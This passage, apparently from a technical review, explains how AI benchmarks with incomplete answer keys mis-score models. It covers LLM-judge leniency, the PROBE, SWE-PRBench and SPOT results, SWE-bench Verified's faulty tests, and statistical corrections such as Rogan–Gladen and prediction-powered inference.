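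These claims are simpler than those in a signaling network. A typical one, "CSK directly activates SRC", names no cell type or disease. Adding such a condition reduces the number of relevant papers, so a careful grader should leave more claims undetermined. An evaluator should report the share of undetermined claims separately, because counting them as false would again mark some correct answers wrong.

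### When LLM judges are too lenient or too strict

A judge in claim-level grading has to decide whether a paper supports a claim. It can wrongly accept a claim that the paper doesn't support or wrongly reject one that it does.

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, found an LLM judge too lenient. They tested "deep research" systems, which search the literature and write long reports with citations, on computer science questions. Fifteen researchers judged 80 claims from these reports against excerpts from the cited papers. They agreed with the LLM judge 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the LLM had accepted the claim and the researcher had not. The LLM therefore rated claims as fully supported about 22 percentage points more often than the researchers did. Agreement rose to 75% when one system,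 Elicit, was excluded, because the researchers had found its claims confusing.

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) contains 12,553 biomedical questions that science has not yet answered, so it has no answer key that could be incomplete. Jeong examined 4,863 citations that three AI models produced while working on such questions. Fewer than 1% had an identifier that did not lead to a source. But when GLM-5.1 read the title and abstract of each real source, it judged that 15.9% did not support the claim they were cited for. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, put the figure at 10.6%.

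A claim can be true even if its citation is wrong. In one case, a model gave a roughly correct figure for the efficacy of a COVID-19 vaccine but cited a study of eye disease. A grader that checked only the cited paper would have rejected the figure.

Jeong, who is not a medical specialist, then read 50 of the citations without seeing the LLM judges' verdicts and marked 6 as wrong. GLM-5.1 had marked 18 as wrong and Opus 11, and each had marked 5 of Jeong's 6. Jeong suggests that the LLMs may be too strict about borderline support, or that a non-specialist may accept a paper because it is on the right topic, even if it doesn't establish the claim.

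The choice of citations probably contributed too. Jeong selected the 50 to include many that the LLMs had rejected or disagreed on. Once a judge has rejected a citation, a human reader can only agree or be more lenient, so a sample with many rejections makes the judge look strict. The figures of 6, 11 and 18 therefore can't be used to estimate the error rates among all the citations.

The two studies also used different standards of support. Hwang and colleagues told their researchers to call a claim fully supported only if the sources backed every part of it. Jeong counted a citation as wrong only if it gave no support at all, and put partial support in a separate category. A judge that treated nearly complete support as complete and weak support as none could be too lenient by Hwang's standard and too strict by Jeong's. The readers differed too, and a researcher in the field is more likely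 than an outsider to notice that a paper leaves part of a claim unproven.

For context-specific claims, how partial support is counted matters most. Jeong took 25 citations that a judge had rated as partial support and applied a stricter rule, which excluded evidence that was tangential, about the wrong population or in the wrong direction. Ten of the 25 were then rated "no support". Opus had rated 28% of all citations as partial. If 40% of those also failed the stricter rule, the rate of wrong citations based on its ratings would roughly double, from 10.6% to about 22%. This increase would be larger than the five-point difference between the two judges, although 25 citations are too few for a precise estimate.

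More detailed instructions can make judges more consistent. OpenBioRQ grades whole answers with a checklist of five to eight criteria, which an LLM writes for each question before grading. The checklist raised the correlation between two judges' scores from 0.35 to 0.82. For a question about treating Alzheimer's disease through the brain's waste-clearance system, the criteria include naming a particular protein as a target and acknowledging that no such therapy has entered a trial for the disease.

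The higher correlation shows that the judges apply the same criteria, but the criteria may still be incomplete. An answer that names a different, equally sound target gets no credit for it, so the checklist is itself a small reference set. Having an LLM write complete reference answers is riskier. When Jeong tried this, nearly all the citations were to real papers, but about 74% did not support the claim.

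### What expert grading costs

Hwang and colleagues paid their main group of five experts an average of $31 an hour. Reading and ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. When the experts also rated separate qualities and checked five to eight claims in each report, it took 90 minutes, or about $47 for three reports. The first round consisted of 200 rankings without these extra steps, each done by two experts, which comes to roughly 320 hours and $10,000.

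Two experts gave the same verdict on a pair of reports only 55% of the time, or 83% if one expert's tie counts as half an agreement with the other's preference. The CIViC experts, who judged one claim at a time against selected passages, agreed on 78% of their labels. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but personal taste probably affects judgments less when the question is narrow.

More specialised experts may agree with an LLM judge less. In the deep research study, experts' verdicts on how well citations supported claims matched the LLM's in 63% of 60 comparisons when the questions were close to their own field, and in 53% of 75 comparisons when they had written the questions about their own research. The difference could be due to chance, and the more specialised experts agreed with the LLM more on whether passages were relevant. But if the difference is real, an LLM judge is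 least dependable where a specialist would know that a result holds only in one cell line. In a few hours, such a specialist can grade a random sample of claims that the LLM has also graded, which lets evaluators correct the LLM's overall figure.

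## Bug and error finding with partial lists of defects

Nobody knows every bug in a large program, so a benchmark for bug finding must use a partial list. Bugs are easier to check than most biological claims, because anyone who doubts a report can usually run the program and see whether it fails. It is harder to decide whether a real bug is worth fixing.

### PROBE and the bugs that maintainers fixed

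*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses as its reference set bugs fixed by maintainers, the programmers who look after a piece of software and decide which changes to accept. The team copied 20 open-source repositories (project folders with a full history of changes) written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript as they stood on 1 January 2025, and collected the bugs in those copies that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. An AI agent searches each copy for bugs without internet access or the later history, and the benchmark compares its reports with the fixes.

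Programmers made 13,254 commits, or saved sets of changes, to the repositories in those 18 months. An LLM picked out 4,296 that fixed bugs and described the 4,763 candidate bugs they fixed. Paina and colleagues removed duplicates, bugs introduced after the copy was made and bugs they could not trace back to it, which left 2,457. Some of these are probably mistakes. The researchers checked 100 by hand and rejected 12. An LLM rejected 17 of the same 100, but only six bugs were rejected in both checks. Since the two checks agreed little more than chance would predict, the team kept the whole set.

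An agent and a maintainer may describe the same bug very differently. To match reports with reference bugs, a program first compares the location, wording and code of each report with every reference bug in the repository, and discards pairs with nothing in common. Gemini 3.5 Flash then decides whether fixing the cause of one bug would also fix the other. In a test with 67 known matches, it found 65 or 66 in each run and added at most one false match, so poor matching is unlikely to explain low scores on the benchmark.

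When Paina and colleagues asked an agent to search a whole repository in one session, it stopped early. Each of the two models they tested this way reported fewer than 100 bugs across all 20 repositories and found less than 1% of the reference set. The team therefore divided the files into 740 groups and ran a separate session on each. GPT-5.6 Sol then had the highest recall, at 20.8%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest precision, at 8.1%. Models with higher recall mostly achieved it by reporting more bugs.

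The 8.1% maximum applies only to these longer searches. In single sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 had a precision of 17% and GPT-5.6 Luna had 32%, but these figures are based on only 86 and 65 reports, respectively.

### What a perfect bug finder would score

The maintainers were still fixing the old bugs when the 18 months ended. Paina and colleagues estimated how many more the maintainers would fix at the same pace by fitting three standard statistical curves to the timing of the fixes. They counted time in bug-fixing commits instead of days so that busy and quiet months would not distort the result. Depending on the curve, maintainers would fix 5,195 to 5,884 of the bugs within five years and 7,197 to 9,389 within ten.

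PROBE's precision ceiling of 26% to 47% is the estimated share of all bugs that the reference set covers. The set contains 2,457 bugs, and estimates of the total number run from 5,195 to 9,389. A bug finder that reported every bug and nothing else would have a true precision of 100%, but its measured precision would be 47% under the lowest estimate and 26% under the highest.

The ceiling depends heavily on the time limit. Without one, the three curves' predictions range from 13,030 to 747,859 fixes, so the data don't show how many of the bugs maintainers would eventually fix. The curves are more reliable over short periods. When Paina and colleagues fitted them to the first half of each repository's fixes, the curves predicted 4% to 12% too few for the second half.

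A finder that reports only a few bugs could also exceed the ceiling by choosing bugs that maintainers tend to fix early. GPT-5.6 Luna's 32% in single sessions is above the lowest estimate of the ceiling. But the ceiling is a fair comparison for agents that report thousands of bugs, and 8.1% is less than a third of the lowest estimate. The short collection period therefore explains only part of the low precision.

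### Whether the unmatched reports were real bugs

To find out whether the other reports were false, Paina and colleagues sampled 100 reports from each of nine models and gave them to a panel of LLM judges. The judges had access to the code and were instructed to demonstrate each bug with an input that a real user might supply. Two models judged every report. If they disagreed, two others judged it, and if those disagreed too, the report counted as inconclusive. Among the reports with a conclusive verdict, the panel confirmed 96% of those that matched the reference set and 84% of those that didn't.

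The table shows five of the models. Dividing measured precision by the share of reports the panel confirmed gives a rough estimate of coverage.

| Model | Recall | Measured precision | Confirmed by the panel | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15.2% | 8.1% | 94% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.0% | 6.9% | 95% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 16.9% | 6.7% | 95% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.8% | 6.4% | 73% | 9% |
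| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.9% | 5.8% | 64% | 9% |

Models with nearly the same measured precision can differ greatly in reliability. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash are only 0.3 points apart in measured precision, but the panel rejected about one in twenty of Sol's reports and more than one in four of Gemini's.

One of the researchers then graded 180 of the reports without knowing which model had written them or what the panel had decided. The researcher and the panel both reached a verdict on 131 of these reports and agreed on 93% of them (Cohen's κ = 0.77). In all nine disagreements, the panel had accepted a report that the researcher rejected, so the panel was probably somewhat too generous.

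The 93% also leaves out 43 reports that the researcher was unsure about, 35 of which the panel had confirmed. Of all 180 reports, the researcher confirmed 103 (57%) and rejected 34 (19%). By the researcher's judgment, between 57% and 81% of the reports were real bugs, compared with 85% for the panel's whole sample. An evaluator could use the 180 double-graded reports to correct the panel's figure. But even 57% is about eight times the measured precision of a typical model, so most of the reports that PROBE counts as errors describe real bugs.

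### Real bugs that maintainers may never fix

The agents were no better at finding bugs that maintainers fixed early than ones they fixed late, so Paina and colleagues assume that the agents would match later fixes at the same rate. If so, maintainers would fix 21% to 27% of the reported bugs within ten years. If 85% of the reports are valid, more than two-thirds of the valid ones would still be unfixed by then, and if only 57% are valid, more than half of the valid ones would be unfixed.

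A bug report can be correct even if the maintainers don't consider the bug important. PROBE's reference set is a reasonable guide to which bugs maintainers choose to fix, but it doesn't reliably show which reports are correct.

The agents also tended to find different kinds of bugs from those the maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the agents' reports and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Code that handled some supported types of input but not others accounted for 8% of the agents' reports and 18% of the maintainers' fixes. The maintainers also fixed more bugs that appear only on a particular platform or software version, or that can be noticed only by looking at a chart or page.

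Paina and colleagues argue that if lack of time were the only reason maintainers left bugs unfixed, those bugs would be similar to the ones they fixed, and conclude that the reference set reflects the maintainers' priorities. But maintainers can only fix bugs they know about. A chart that looks wrong is likely to attract complaints, while a wrong sign in a rarely used formula could go unnoticed for years, even if it is serious. Paina and colleagues accept that maintainers may be unaware of some bugs, but their data cannot separate these from bugs that maintainers decided to leave. Researchers could separate them by sending maintainers a random sample of the unmatched reports and counting how many they fix.

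Agents tend to find the same bugs as one another, so adding the confirmed reports to the reference set would favour agents similar to those that made the reports. A one-sided review has the same bias. Within a typical bug type, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. Other models found 87% of the reference bugs that all nine Luna runs had found, but only 5% of those that no Luna run had found.

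Low recall is easier to interpret because an incomplete list cannot explain it. The best agent missed about four-fifths of the bugs that maintainers thought worth fixing.

### Three ways to grade code review comments

In code review, a programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, and others comment on it before it becomes part of the program. An AI reviewer has to find problems in one change instead of in a whole repository. Human reviewers' comments make a convenient reference set, but people rarely write down every problem they could have found.

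*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) accounts for correct comments that human reviewers did not make by having an LLM judge assign one of three labels. A comment is "confirmed" if it raises the same issue as a human comment, "plausible" if it is factually correct but no human made it, and "fabricated" if it makes a false claim or refers to code that the model was not shown. The benchmark has 350 pull requests, and Kumar tested eight models on 100 of them. None found more than about 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. The share of each model's comments that were fabricated ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 42% for Llama 3.3.

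The labels separate unlisted correct comments from false ones, but both still lower the overall score. Suppose one model makes a single comment, which is confirmed, and another makes the same comment plus four plausible ones. Their recall is the same, but the second model's precision is 20% instead of 100%. Precision has a weight of 0.25, so the second model loses 0.20 points. It loses another 0.04 on an efficiency term, which also measures the confirmed share of comments, and there is a further penalty when plausible comments exceed 70% of the total. These are large deductions on a benchmark where the best models average about 0.15. Four fabricated comments would lower the score by 0.44, so a correct comment that no human made loses a model more than half as many points as a false one.

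The evidence that the judge applies the labels correctly is also limited. Kumar compared its verdicts on 30 comments, ten from each category, with labels assigned separately using the written criteria, and found 83% agreement (κ = 0.75). A second LLM agreed with the judge on 79% of 127 comments. These checks suggest that the criteria are fairly clear, but 30 comments are too few to show how often the judge calls a false comment plausible.

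Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CODEREVIEWBENCH*, let the programmer decide what is correct. If the author of a pull request makes a change that an AI reviewer suggested, the suggestion counts as useful, and if not, it counts as a false positive. An LLM has compared suggestions with later changes in more than 500,000 pull requests, covering 18 review tools. (Most of the researchers work for Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks.)

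PROBE's maintainers never saw the agents' reports, whereas these programmers were shown the suggestions. Ignoring a suggestion is therefore better evidence that it was unimportant, but it isn't conclusive, because the programmer may not have read it or may have planned to deal with it later. More than half of the pull requests showed no human activity after the AI review. The default filters remove these and some other unsuitable cases, which leaves 41% of the data.

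This method also lets a tool influence its own reference set. A programmer may fix a problem only because the tool pointed it out, and that problem then counts as one the tool found. Recall on this benchmark therefore cannot be compared with recall on PROBE, where the agents had no influence on what the maintainers fixed.

To test whether programmers' responses reflect the quality of the suggestions, Zhang and colleagues had experts assess 150 comments from 11 tools. The experts found 36 accurate, 80 partly accurate and 34 inaccurate. They rated 55 of the comments only partly accurate because a later commit had already fixed the problem. Zhang and colleagues counted these as accurate too, since the problem existed when the tool commented, for a total of 91 real issues (61%). Tools with a higher share of comments judged accurate by the experts also tended to have higher measured precision,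 with a rank correlation of 0.69.

The adjustment is sensible, but it makes the check less independent. The experts could see the later commits, and a suggestion is counted as useful in the benchmark when a later commit fixes the problem. Part of the correlation may therefore come from using the same evidence twice. A cleaner test would show the experts only the code the tool had seen.

Zhang and colleagues also maintain a conventional reference set of 136 expert-labelled issues in 50 pull requests, and it has gaps too. They found 41 groups of similar comments in which at least three different tools raised a concern missing from the list. In one group, ten tools reported the same off-by-one error. The list also includes six issues that none of 20 tools found, and at least three other entries that were wrong or debatable. As with the signaling networks, agreement between tools is only a guide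 to which comments to check first.

The two reference sets rank the tools similarly on precision, again with a correlation of 0.69, but they do not agree on F1 (−0.05). Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to recall. Programmers fix the problems they care about, while experts try to list everything, so a missed issue means something different in each set.

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) chose not to report precision in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*. They tested whether an AI reviewer finds more problems if it can see the record of how a coding agent wrote the code, including its plans and failed attempts. An LLM wrote the 882 comments in their reference set by comparing the agents' code with a reference solution. The set covers only the problems visible in that comparison, and Luo and colleagues say that counting any reviewer comment outside the set as false would give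 a misleading estimate of precision.

When precision isn't measured, a method could score well by making a huge number of comments, so it helps to compare comment counts. Across six combinations of coding model and review software, reviewers who saw only the code made 1,945 comments and found 428 of the reference problems. With the best method of presenting the agent's record, they made 1,994 comments and found 574. Comments rose by 3% and problems found by 34%, so the improvement didn't come from commenting more. These figures don't show how many of the comments a programmer would find wrong or useless.

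### Errors that authors admitted

Scientific papers also contain errors that nobody has listed. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers with 91 known errors. Each error led to a correction or retraction, and the paper's own authors acknowledged it. That makes the listed errors unusually reliable, but those authors had no reason to list every other mistake in their papers.

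Son and colleagues nevertheless treat the list as complete, so any other error a model reports counts as a false positive. They considered real unlisted errors very unlikely, based on case studies in mathematics and materials science where experts found that the models often made mistakes typical of students. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, and most of its extra reports may well have been wrong.

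The rule is still hard to justify for stronger models. Models are prompted to find every error in the paper, but the list contains only those serious enough to require a correction or retraction. Of the 83 papers, 76 have one listed error. Going by the published figures, o3 reported about four errors per paper, so its precision would have been below 30% even if it had found all 91 listed errors. A reader who found the serious error and three real but minor ones would have a precision of 25%.

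Recall on SPOT has since risen sharply, at least for mathematical errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, June 2026) reports results for 29 errors in equations and proofs from 26 mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them on its own. The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which divides a paper into sections and has the model study each one at length, found 89.7%.

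| System | Errors tested | What counted as finding an error | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | All 91 | Same location and same error | 21.1% |
| o3, any of four attempts | 37 in equations and proofs | Same location and same error | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29 in equations and proofs | Logically equivalent error | 55.2% |
| PAT | 29 in equations and proofs | Logically equivalent error | 89.7% |

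Jayaram and colleagues note that their figures aren't directly comparable with the original ones, because their grader accepted any logically equivalent description of the error. The choice of papers also affects the scores. The full benchmark includes 27 cases of duplicated images, and o3 found none in four attempts, while it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs in the same number of attempts. PAT's 89.7% is a large improvement over Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same errors with the same grader, but the increase from 21.1% to 89.7% also reflects easier grading and a narrower set of errors.

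The PAT results don't include precision. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of authors who used an earlier version of PAT before submitting papers to two computer science conferences. Only 56% of respondents at one conference and 65% at the other said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual, although more than 90% at both found it mostly or very helpful. Respondents may not be typical users, and the surveys did not count individual false claims.

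### Errors that researchers planted

A researcher who adds errors to a paper has a complete list of them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (November 2026), Litvak reported planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing some statements and deleting important ones. The deletions mattered because a first version of the test was too easy, and the models found nearly all the errors. An LLM judge compared reviews from general-purpose models and two commercial tools with the list of planted errors.

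The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of the errors, and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system pointed out that some might be unreported.

The test measures recall on the planted errors but not precision, because the original papers had faults of their own. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and found 71 of the planted errors. If each error corresponds to one comment, between 14% and nearly 100% of the comments were correct. With reasoning turned off, the same model made 704 comments and found 66 errors. The test doesn't show whether the additional comments were mistakes or valid criticisms of the original papers.

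Running the systems on the unaltered papers would show which comments were unrelated to the planted errors, but someone would still have to judge whether those comments were correct. Litvak suggests having experts check each reported issue by hand.

A recall of 71% on planted errors also doesn't mean the system finds 71% of real ones. Litvak spread the errors evenly over many categories, but some kinds are probably much more common in practice. Litvak did not check all 100 errors by hand, so a few may not be genuine. The errors in SPOT, by contrast, occurred naturally, but they include only the ones that somebody noticed and the authors admitted.

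### Hidden tests for code fixes

When the task is to fix a known bug, a benchmark can run the corrected program instead of comparing the fix with a list. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report or feature request and the code as it was at the time. It then runs tests the model has not seen, most of which come from the original programmers' solution. It accepts any fix that passes, even one the original programmers never thought of. In principle this solves the problem of missing answers, but a test written for one solution can reject another that works equally well.

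In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks, after human reviewers had screened out many faulty ones. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the task description.

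That figure applies only to the audited tasks. It corresponds to 82 faulty tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The audit did not measure the rate among the other 362 tasks, but it is probably much lower, because faulty tasks are more likely to be among those that a strong model fails.

The 59.4% also covers several kinds of fault:

| Fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Approximate number |
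|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

Only the overly strict tests in the first row closely resemble an incomplete answer key. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. A model could fix the problem correctly and still fail because it chose another name. Where the tests check for an undescribed feature, a solution may do everything the description asks and still fail. A better description would help in both cases, but accepting more solutions would help only in the first.

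Strict tests also favor models that have seen the original solution. A model that memorized the name "get_annotation" in training can pass a test that a better programmer would fail. Zhang and colleagues note that the benchmark was retired in February 2026, after the discovery that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes word for word.

SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, has different tasks, so its error rate can't be inferred from the 59.4%. According to Kumar, people expanded its task descriptions. That should reduce the number of tests that require something the model was never told, but tests can still reject a correct solution that fits a detailed description.

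## Estimating the true score from a sample of unmatched answers

An evaluator can estimate a system's true precision without checking every unmatched answer. Experts grade a random sample of these answers, and the share they accept is the estimate for the rest. An LLM judge can make the estimate more precise if the evaluator also measures how often the judge is wrong.

### Grading a random sample

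The procedure has four steps:

1. Match the system's answers to the reference set and count the matched ones as correct.
2. Draw a random sample of the unmatched answers.
3. Have experts grade the sample against evidence, without telling them which system gave an answer or what any LLM judge thought of it.
4. Apply the share they accept to all the unmatched answers, and add the matched ones.

If a system gives *n* answers, *m* of them match, and the experts accept a share *s* of the sample, then:

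estimated true precision = (*m* + (*n* − *m*) × *s*) / *n*

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 300 match the reference set, and experts accept 60 of 100 sampled unmatched answers. The estimated true precision is (300 + 700 × 0.6)/1,000 = 72%, compared with a measured precision of 30%. The reference set therefore covers about 42% (300/720) of the system's correct answers.

Only the unmatched answers add uncertainty. For a sample of *k* answers, the 95% margin of error is:

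1.96 × ((*n* − *m*)/*n*) × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*k*)

In the example, the margin is 6.7 points, so the interval runs from about 65% to 79%. Drawing the 100 answers from all 1,000 would have given a margin of 8.8 points, because the experts would have graded about 30 answers that already had a match. The formula is unreliable for very small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a statistics package that does not report any result based on fewer than 15 human labels.

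Matched answers can be wrong too. On PROBE, the panel of LLM judges confirmed 96% of the matched reports. If the rate were the same here, the estimate would fall from 72% to 71%. Adding a few dozen matched answers to the sample would show whether the drop is larger.

Experts will not be able to judge some answers. If they accept 60, reject 30 and leave 10 undetermined, true precision is between 72% and 79% before sampling error. The evaluator should report both figures.

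The margin also assumes that the sampled answers are independent. Answers taken from the same paper tend to be right or wrong together, so 100 answers from ten papers give a less precise estimate than 100 answers from 100 papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of human and AI reviews of 82 papers, allows for this by resampling whole papers. It recalculates its result 10,000 times, each time drawing 82 papers at random with repeats allowed, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

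### Correcting an LLM judge with the Rogan–Gladen formula

An LLM judge can grade all 700 unmatched answers cheaply, but its pass rate may differ from the share that are correct. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge that agrees with experts 90% of the time can still put a system's score up to ten points too high or too low. It could therefore reverse the order of two systems almost 20 points apart by overrating the weaker one and underrating the stronger one.

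Two figures describe the judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Rogan and Gladen published a correction based on these figures in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges:

share correct = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

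If the judge passes 60% of the unmatched answers, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the corrected share is 0.4/0.7, or 57%. The overall estimate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.57 = 70%. This is consistent with the counts. If 400 of the 700 unmatched answers are correct, the judge passes 360 of them and 60 of the 300 wrong ones, for a total of 420, which is the 60% pass rate above.

The correction is small here because the judge passed 60 wrong answers and rejected 40 correct ones, and these errors nearly cancel. If only 10% of the unmatched answers were correct, the same judge would pass 27% of them. It overrates systems when fewer than two-thirds of their unmatched answers are correct and underrates them when more are, so its raw scores make systems look more alike than they are.

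The formula is unreliable when the denominator is close to zero, because any error in the numerator is greatly magnified. It also needs enough labels of both kinds. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reusing them for every system can distort comparisons, because some systems make mistakes that are harder to spot. Suppose 57% of the unmatched answers are correct for two systems, but the judge's specificity is 0.8 for one and 0.6 for the other. Correcting both with 0.8 gives estimates of 57% and 69%, so the second system wrongly appears 12 points better.

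Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case of this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. With Mistral Large as the judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. On these questions, a comparison that used shared error rates ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. Fiedler therefore recommends checking the judge separately on each system before sharing any error rates between them.

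### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average error directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements. For an average, it is the same as an older method from survey statistics called the difference estimator. The judge grades every unmatched answer, experts grade a random sample, and the evaluator calculates:

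share correct = judge's pass rate on all − (judge's pass rate on the sample − experts' pass rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge passes 60% of the 700 unmatched answers. In a random sample of 100, it passes 64 and the experts pass 61. The judge's pass rate is three points too high on the sample, so the estimate is 60 − 3 = 57%, and overall precision is 70%. The experts' grades alone would have given 61% and 73%. The estimate is lower with the judge's grades because the judge passed 64% of the sample but only 60% of the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a higher proportion of good answers.

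If the judge is often wrong about individual answers, subtracting its average error can add more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) therefore gives the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

share correct = experts' pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all − judge's pass rate on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The evaluator estimates the best weight from the sample, so the method is essentially never worse than using the experts alone. In the example, the best weight is about 0.7, which gives 58% for the unmatched answers and 71% overall.

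The table compares the methods for the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, when 400 of the 700 unmatched answers are correct and experts grade 100 of the 700. The Rogan–Gladen formula uses sensitivity and specificity estimated from those 100 grades. The last column shows how many expert grades would give the same margin of error without a judge.

| Method | Typical margin on overall precision | Equivalent number of expert grades |
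|---|---|---|
| Experts only | ±6.8 points | 100 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±6.8 points | 100 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.2 points | about 170 |
| PPI++ | ±4.8 points | about 200 |

In this case, using the judge does not improve the Rogan–Gladen estimate, because uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity and specificity cancels the benefit of grading every answer. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples. Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and found none accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat human grading alone.

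PPI++ saves more expert grades when the judge's grades correlate more strongly with the experts'. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of expert grades needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the square of this correlation. The judge in the table has a squared correlation of 0.5, so using it roughly halves the number of expert grades needed. Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using from about 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2.

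The correction will often save fewer expert labels for the strongest systems. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, no correction of this kind can save more than half of the expert labels. A judge that can look up papers may be more accurate than a system answering from memory, but the evaluator would have to test that.

Prediction-powered inference makes no assumptions about how good the judge is, but it does make some about the data:

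- The expert sample must be a random draw from the answers that the judge grades. If experts pick the answers that look most interesting, the judge's average error on those may differ from its error on the rest.
- The evaluator must not use the same expert grades to improve the judge's prompt, since the judge would then look more accurate on the sample than it is elsewhere.
- The experts' grades count as the truth. If the experts are too lenient, the corrected estimate will be too high.

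Violating the first assumption can cause a large error. Suppose an evaluator borrows expert grades from an earlier test in which 80% of the answers were correct. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 would have passed 76% of the answers in that test, which makes it look four points too strict. Adding four points to the 60% it passed on the new test gives 64%, although the true share is 57%. As Lee and colleagues point out, the Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 57% if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets. It is therefore better when the expert grades come from another dataset, while PPI++ is better when experts can grade a fresh random sample.

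Some evaluators use earlier results to choose which comparisons to label next. Most versions of prediction-powered inference don't account for this, but *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings built from such comparisons.

### Importance sampling for many systems

Grading a new sample for every system soon becomes expensive. When two systems give many of the same answers, some grades for one can also be used to estimate the other's score. Importance sampling can reuse these grades without bias.

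Suppose systems A and B each give 1,000 answers, 600 of which they share, and experts grade a random 100 from each. On average, the 200 grades include 120 for shared answers, 40 for answers that only A gave and 40 for answers that only B gave. Suppose the experts accept 84 of the 120 shared answers and 20 of the 40 from B alone. Shared answers make up 60% of B's output and 70% of them are correct, while half of the other 40% are correct, so B's estimated precision is 62%. Simply pooling the 160 grades for B's answers would give (84 + 20)/160 = 65%, which is too high because shared answers can enter the sample through either system and are overrepresented. Counting each answer from B alone twice and leaving out those from A alone corrects this, giving (84 + 2 × 20)/(120 + 2 × 40) = 62%.

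*Importance sampling for unbiased on-demand evaluation of knowledge base population* (Chaganty, Paranjape and colleagues, 2017) uses this method to correct the scoring of an annual NIST competition. The competing systems read a large set of documents and report relations between people, organisations and places, each with a supporting passage. The organisers pool and judge the answers as at TREC, and add relations that annotators find by hand. Later systems are therefore penalised for correct answers missing from this set, just as later search engines are.

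To measure the penalty, Chaganty and colleagues applied Zobel's check to the 2015 results (70 submissions from 18 teams), rescoring each team's systems without the relations that only that team had found. Among the top 40 systems, F1 fell by a median of 15.5 points under the official rule, which requires a valid supporting passage, and by 2.05 points under a more lenient rule that ignores the passage. Even the smaller drop is larger than the biggest gap between neighbouring systems in the ranking (1.5 points) and about twice the gain from a typical new method, so a developer could make a real improvement and still see the score go down.

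In the replacement method, crowdworkers check a random sample of each new system's answers. The score estimate also uses grades from earlier systems, with weights that depend on how much the systems' answers overlap. A program calculates how many new grades are needed for a given precision. A system that resembles earlier ones needs few, because many of their grades also apply to it.

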